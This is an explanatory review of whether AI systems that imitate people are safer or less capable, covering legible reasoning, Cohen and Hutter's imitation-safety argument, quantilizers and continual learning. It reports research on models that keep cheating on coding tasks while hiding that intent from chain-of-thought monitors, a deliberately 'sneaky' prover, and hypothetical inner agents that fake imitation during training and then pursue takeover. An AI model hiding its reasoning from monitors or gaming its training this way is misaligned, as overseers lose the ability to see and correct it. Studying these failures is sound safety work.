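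A language model can predict a person's answer without reproducing the reason for it. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 people to rate three sunscreen products and explain their ratings. The explanations simulated by language models sounded plausible but often repeated the product description instead of giving the person's own reason for accepting or rejecting the product. A company that relied on these explanations might lower the price of a product that people had rejected for its texture.

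None of these studies tested the strongest models available by autumn 2026. The best supported conclusion is that greater capability improves a model's knowledge of people, but training it to give approved or correct answers often makes its own choices less typical of people.

### The cost of readable reasoning

Predicting people well does not make a model's reasoning readable, and neither does training for correct answers, so developers have tried rewarding readability directly.

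*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct answers. It became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a separate comparison, this reward made the language of the reasoning more consistent but slightly lowered performance. They kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. The drop in performance was small, but the reward only encouraged the model to use one language, and reasoning in one language can still be hard to follow.

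In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to write solutions that people can check. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, reports that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. They then trained two models together. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

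As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's, even though only the small verifier had taken part in the training. The helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only for correctness, so there was a tradeoff between accuracy and ease of checking.

Later work found a different risk in rewarding models for how their reasoning looks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Its reasoning was still readable but had become a worse guide to what the model was doing. In September 2026, OpenAI said that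 GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models.

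## What a human-like system gives up above the human level

Some researchers want AI to resemble people because they think it would be safer. A system that does only what people would do should not cause a catastrophe that no person has ever caused, but it also should not make a discovery that no person could make. How much it gives up depends on how much protection the resemblance offers and how much a faithful copy of a person could still achieve.

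### The safety case for copying people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. But training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell from a person's. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects an advanced imitator to cause extinction needs to explain carefully how the training would go wrong, and they answer six such explanations.

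Cohen and Hutter consider one objection, which they trace to David Krueger, that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator that has seen a lot of competent work might learn the simpler idea and pursue X by any means available, including taking control of anything that could interfere. They reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and nobody in the data takes over the world to guarantee a result. There is some evidence for this in chess, where the Maia networks learned the habits of players in their own rating bands, even though "play well" is a simpler idea than "play like someone rated 1100".

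Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an imitator must be able to plan in order to predict people who plan, and that it must choose what to compute. Either ability might produce a goal-seeking part inside the imitator that tries to gain more control. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine takes in a goal, a set of actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. If the routine works out which emails would get computers built, nothing happens until something sends the emails. They also argue that the part that chooses what to compute has never affected anything outside its own calculation. The simplest model that fits its experience is one in which its choices have no outside effect, so it has no reason to try to influence the world.

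Another objection adapts work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose examples involved reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). A network might contain an agent with its own goals that imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then acts on those goals once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would learn from predicting people that it runs on a computer on Earth or that its outputs alter its own parameters. They also point out that another part of the network must work out what a person would do. The agent's only useful job during training is to approve that answer, which a constant could do equally well, so training should put the agent's parameters to better use. They acknowledge that this last step is not conclusive.

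The other two objections are more exotic. A model of human writing might infer that its text is part of a story about a superintelligence and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story would not contain a plan that works. Paul Christiano has suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that its data comes from intelligent beings elsewhere, who could slip in harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis explains the same data without these beings. Christiano claims only that his argument may be right.

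These replies give reasons to think the failures are unlikely, but they are not experimental results. They also depend on the imitation being good wherever the system acts, and imitators are least reliable in situations their training data do not cover. The conclusion is also narrow, because people commit fraud and start wars, and a faithful imitator of people would sometimes try to do the same.

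The argument also applies to only one imitated person at a time. A thousand copies of an engineer, each working at a hundred times her speed, would do the work of a hundred thousand engineers. Imitation may therefore limit the quality of each idea much more than the amount of work done. But nobody has ever directed a large workforce of her own copies, so human data provides little evidence about what the engineer would do with one.

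Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, was more concerned that imitation might stop working as it was scaled up than that it would become dangerous. If it did stop working, he expected developers to replace it or add something to it.

### A robot that learns to fail

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the Arbital website, Christiano explained one way that imitating people could stop keeping a system safe. He considers a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and does that. The copycat is appealing because it never does anything the user wouldn't do. For example, it won't carry out an elaborate plan to take power unless the user would. This protection is unusually easy to understand.

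He thinks several obvious problems have answers. The user can operate the machine by remote control, which gives "what the user would do" a clear meaning. If the user is bad at the task, another AI can help with the parts people find hard, and the copycat can imitate the two together. This second answer matters for capability because the copycat no longer has to imitate an unaided human.

The serious problem is that people and machines have different abilities. In Christiano's example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

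Several natural measures of imitation then favour a robot that always fails. If the robot fails with probability f, its chance of doing the same thing as the person is 0.05 × f, which is highest when f is 1. The KL divergence of the robot from the person is log(1/0.05) = 3.0 if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. The cross-entropy loss that the chess imitators use is always infinite, because the robot cannot stack quickly, but the only part the robot can reduce is −0.05 × log f, which is lowest when it always fails.

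Not every measure gives this result. Suppose a judge sees one attempt and guesses whether it was the person's or the robot's. The judge will be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails only 5% of the time. But even this measure doesn't reward the robot for stacking the blocks slowly and reliably, which the user wants but the person never did.

Any imitator that lacks some ability of the person it copies can run into this problem. Christiano concludes that designers have no guarantee that a copycat will do only what its user would do, and that they shouldn't want such a guarantee. The obvious alternative is to build a robot that maximises something, such as the result the user was aiming for or a person's rating of how well it copied the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible, but it brings back the risks of maximisation that made copying attractive.

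### The price of an action people rarely take

Between copying and maximising lies the anchored search of the earlier sections, in which a system seeks value but pays a penalty for departing from a human policy. The price of an action that people rarely take is easy to work out. Suppose people take it with probability p and the system is to take it every time. The system's policy gives this action a probability of 1 and all others 0, so only one term of its KL divergence from the human policy remains:

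1 × log(1/p) = log(1/p).

The penalty for always taking one action is 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if half of people would take it, 4.6 if one in a hundred would, and 13.8 if one in a million would. In the opposite direction, which ordinary tree search uses, the penalty is infinite because the system gives zero probability to the other actions people take.

The total penalty on an action rises slowly as the action gets rarer among people, so a modest change in the penalty rate can make a large difference. Suppose an action that people take one time in a million is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. By the formula for anchored search, the system takes that action 2.2% of the time when λ, the penalty per nat, is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time when λ is 0.05. A designer who wants discoveries that people hardly ever make has to accept a penalty that weak. The system will then take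 a disastrous action just as often if it mistakenly estimates the action's value to be 1.

A small KL divergence from human behavior can also allow a large risk, because the divergence is an average over everything the system might do. A policy only one nat from human behavior could still have a 9.5% chance of an outcome that people produce one time in a million. Divergence also adds up over a series of decisions. A chess program that departs from human play by 0.1 nats on each of 138 moves has the same total divergence as one that plays 137 moves exactly as people would and then makes a one-in-a-million choice. The trade-off curves for chess showed how much strength a program gains for a given loss in prediction, but they don't measure how bad its rarest departures are.

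### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting each action separately. The problem that concerned her was a goal that leaves out something its designers care about. In the example given in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a system told to win money on the stock market has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works like this:

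1. It starts from a policy τ that resembles human behaviour, such as an imitation policy.
2. It ranks the possible actions by their estimated value.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a fraction q of the policy's total probability.
4. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities they had in τ.

Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

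expected harm = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ τ(a) c(a),

where π is the quantilizer's policy. The last sum is the expected harm of the human-like policy. The limit holds whatever the harm is, and nobody has to know in advance which actions cause it.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the best 1% of human-like actions. If people doing the same job cause an average of $50 of damage per decision, the quantilizer causes an average of at most $5,000. An action that people take one time in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the human policy is log(100), or 4.6 nats. A policy with the same divergence but no limit on how much each action's probability can increase could take that one-in-a-million action 38% of the time.

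The guarantee becomes less useful as q shrinks. For example, one human-like plan in a thousand might exploit a flaw in how the system estimates value, and so rank above every plan that doesn't.

| q | Average rank among human-like plans | Limit on harm, compared with people | Chance of a plan that exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile | 1 times | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 95th percentile | 10 times | 1% |
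| 0.01 | 99.5th percentile | 100 times | 10% |
| 0.001 | 99.95th percentile | 1,000 times | 100% |

At q = 0.01, the chosen plan ranks about as high as the best of 200 human attempts. That could be well above ordinary human work, but someone who wants an idea that people have one time in a million needs a q close to one in a million. The limit on harm then rises to about a million times the harm people do. The rule doesn't distinguish good rare actions from bad ones, so making the good ones likely also exposes the user to the bad ones. Designers have no reason to accept this trade-off when they trust the measure of success completely, as with winning at chess.

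Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If each choice does its own separate harm, the total is still at most 1/q times the human total. But suppose that a disaster takes three steps, each of which people take one time in a thousand, independently. People would cause it once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take each step one time in ten and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is a million times as often. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, with an efficient way of computing the policy, but under an assumption that costs are independent. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of such sequences.)

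A designer could instead apply the rule once, to whole plans. This keeps the factor at 1/q but loses much of the improvement. Picking one of the best 1% of an average player's games gives a good game by an average player, while picking from the best 1% of moves at every turn could produce far stronger play.

The method also needs variety in the human policy, and a very good predictor may leave little. If the model can predict almost exactly what a particular person will do next, it puts nearly all the probability on one action, and drawing from the top 1% usually gives that action again. A policy based on many people would offer more choice, but it would also include what the most reckless of them would do. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A designer can approximate it by ranking recorded human demonstrations and training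 an imitator only on the best, though the 1/q limit then depends on the imitator's accuracy.

### Why a frozen copy may stop learning

All of these methods treat a person as a fixed source of actions, but people learn. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. For example, a language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

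Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation cannot supply this ability in practice. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next move of a program that is learning the video game Breakout by trial and error, progressing from random moves to skilled play over a million rounds. The network's developers then freeze its weights. The network may accurately copy how the program played at any one stage, but Byrnes expects that it will not keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies that were absent from its training data.

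The teacher improved by changing its weights after each experience, with each change building on the ones before. The frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of these changes using only its temporary activations. An ideal imitator that could consider every computer program would find the teacher's learning rule and run it, but a real network is limited to the functions its layers can compute.

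Byrnes sees the same difference in people. A language model might imitate a person as they are today, and also as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But it could not imitate the learning itself in a way that would extend to years of developing a field that isn't in its training data.

Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment that he says nobody has done. Developers would remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a language model's training text. They would then give the trained model textbooks on the subject to read without changing its weights. Byrnes predicts that it would fail on difficult questions that go beyond the books. The later concepts make sense only to someone who has absorbed the earlier ones, and the model has to work out all of them afresh for every word it writes. A student would take weeks to read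 the same books, but her brain would change as she read.

Byrnes expects someone to build systems that learn continually, but by a method other than imitation. He does not conclude that language models are weak or that AI will stay below the human level.

### Is the limit in imitation or in the network?

Some critics accept much of this but blame the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, so in a single pass it can imitate only about as many successive learning steps as it has layers, however developers train it. A network that carries a large internal state from one step to the next, or that updates its own weights, would not have this limit. If developers trained such a network to match a person's behaviour over years, it might have to learn as the person did. Byrnes agrees this is possible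 in principle but thinks that finding the right learning rule by imitation would take far too much computation.

The signal that updates a system's weights also matters for safety. If a program learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, then keeps learning by trial and error to get a higher score, Byrnes expects it to stop being kind to them quite soon. Cohen and Hutter's argument would apply to the program when the trial and error begins but not at the end. One of Byrnes's critics therefore proposes a system that learns by imitating how people learn, so that it keeps human motives as it improves, but nobody has shown how to build one.

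Another reply is that learning within the context window (the text a model can read at one time) may be enough. When a model writes out its reasoning, the results of its deepest layers become words that its first layers can read on the next pass, so the reasoning can continue for far more steps than the model has layers. Further training could teach it to write explanations suited to how it processes text, and to try another when one doesn't help. Byrnes answers that these notes are like extra textbook pages, which the model still has to understand in one pass. His critics reply that much useful research needs few concepts beyond the established ones, which a model has already learned.

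The experiments on this point are hard to interpret. Networks trained on the recorded learning histories of other programs get better at a task with experience, without any change to their weights. Byrnes objects that they may only be repeating strategies from those histories more quickly. Similarly, someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat an opponent in a video game can then beat that opponent in five minutes, without having become any better at working out strategies.

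### Continuing AlphaZero's climb

To show that an imitator has learned how to learn, it would have to do better than anything its teacher did while it was watching. Byrnes proposes a test of this in chess:

1. Train AlphaZero by self-play from random moves to an Elo rating of 2500, and stop.
2. Train a general-purpose network, such as a transformer, on records of this progress, using as many of the intermediate versions as the researchers like.
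3. Freeze the network and run it without self-play training or any change to its weights.
4. See whether it can continue the improvement and reach 3500.

Byrnes is confident that an imitator can't. One critic thinks a future imitator could, if it had the same access to a chess simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games. A record of those games might not fit in any practical context window. At 200 tokens (words or parts of words) per game, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million training games would take up 5.8 billion tokens.

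Another critic argues that a language model could write out a tree search as text, record a better estimate of each position and then learn from what it had written. This may well work, but learning from the text changes the model's weights, so it would be a different test.

A rating above 2500 would not by itself prove Byrnes wrong, because majority voting and search can make an imitator stronger without learning from experience. A fair test would allow the same computation for every move and compare the network's strength early and late in a long series of games. Researchers would also test a second copy, periodically erasing its record of earlier games. If the first copy kept improving past 2500 and the second didn't, the first must be learning from its games. If neither improved, Byrnes would be right about that network, though a different design might still succeed.

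### The case for learning from experience

If imitation limits how capable a system can become, the obvious alternative is to let it learn from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that copying people can produce competence at many tasks but probably not superhuman ability across many important ones. They write that the best human data are running out in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that existing data by definition don't contain new theorems and technologies. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton's earlier essay, from 2019, argued that the biggest advances come from machines that improve themselves with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge.

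AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using the checker to learn which ones worked. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also argue that training on human approval limits what a system can learn. When an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system cannot learn strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer rewards that come from the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. They argue that a system that learned only from human thought would inherit human mistakes. If someone had trained such a system 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events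 as the work of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

A system trained on human approval should be able to surpass one trained to imitate humans, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found. A mathematician, for example, may be able to check a proof she would never have thought of. Her approval stops helping once she can no longer tell good work from bad, but a formal checker can still verify proofs beyond that point.

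AlphaProof is a favourable case, because a proof that passes the checker is what its designers want. Exam results and heart rates are only proxies for what a user wants, and a system that pursues them hard enough may improve the numbers without helping anyone. Quantilizers are meant to limit this kind of mistake. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second network to turn the user's goal into a combination of measurements and adjust that combination when the user is dissatisfied. That makes human judgement part of the reward again, though now people judge results they have experienced. Their essay doesn't test whether such corrections would come before serious harm.

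### Why frontier models don't settle the question

Today's strongest language models learn by imitation in pretraining and by reinforcement learning in post-training. When such a model does something the people it learned from could not, we can't tell from the result alone whether imitation would have been enough. Its failures are also hard to trace, since they may come from the transformer architecture, the data or the post-training.

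It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning teaches a model something new or makes more likely something that the imitator would already have produced on rare occasions. If a base model finds the solution to a problem once in a thousand attempts, making that solution certain takes 6.9 nats, and the training has made an existing ability reliable. If the base model would find the solution once in a trillion attempts, making it certain still takes only 27.6 nats, but nobody could find it by running the base model repeatedly. For practical purposes, the training would have created the ability.

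Researchers could compare a base model with its post-trained version by giving the base model many attempts at problems the post-trained version solves and using a checker to pick out the correct answers. The problems would have to be new, and the pretraining text would have to exclude writing by models that had already learned from rewards, or the base model would be imitating those models as well as people. This comparison would show what imitation can reach with repeated sampling, but not whether an imitator can keep learning. Testing that would require something more like the AlphaZero test.

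The mixture also means the safety argument for imitation does not apply to these models. Cohen and Hutter themselves distinguish imitators from systems trained by reinforcement learning, which choose actions to maximise reward even if they could work out that people want something else.
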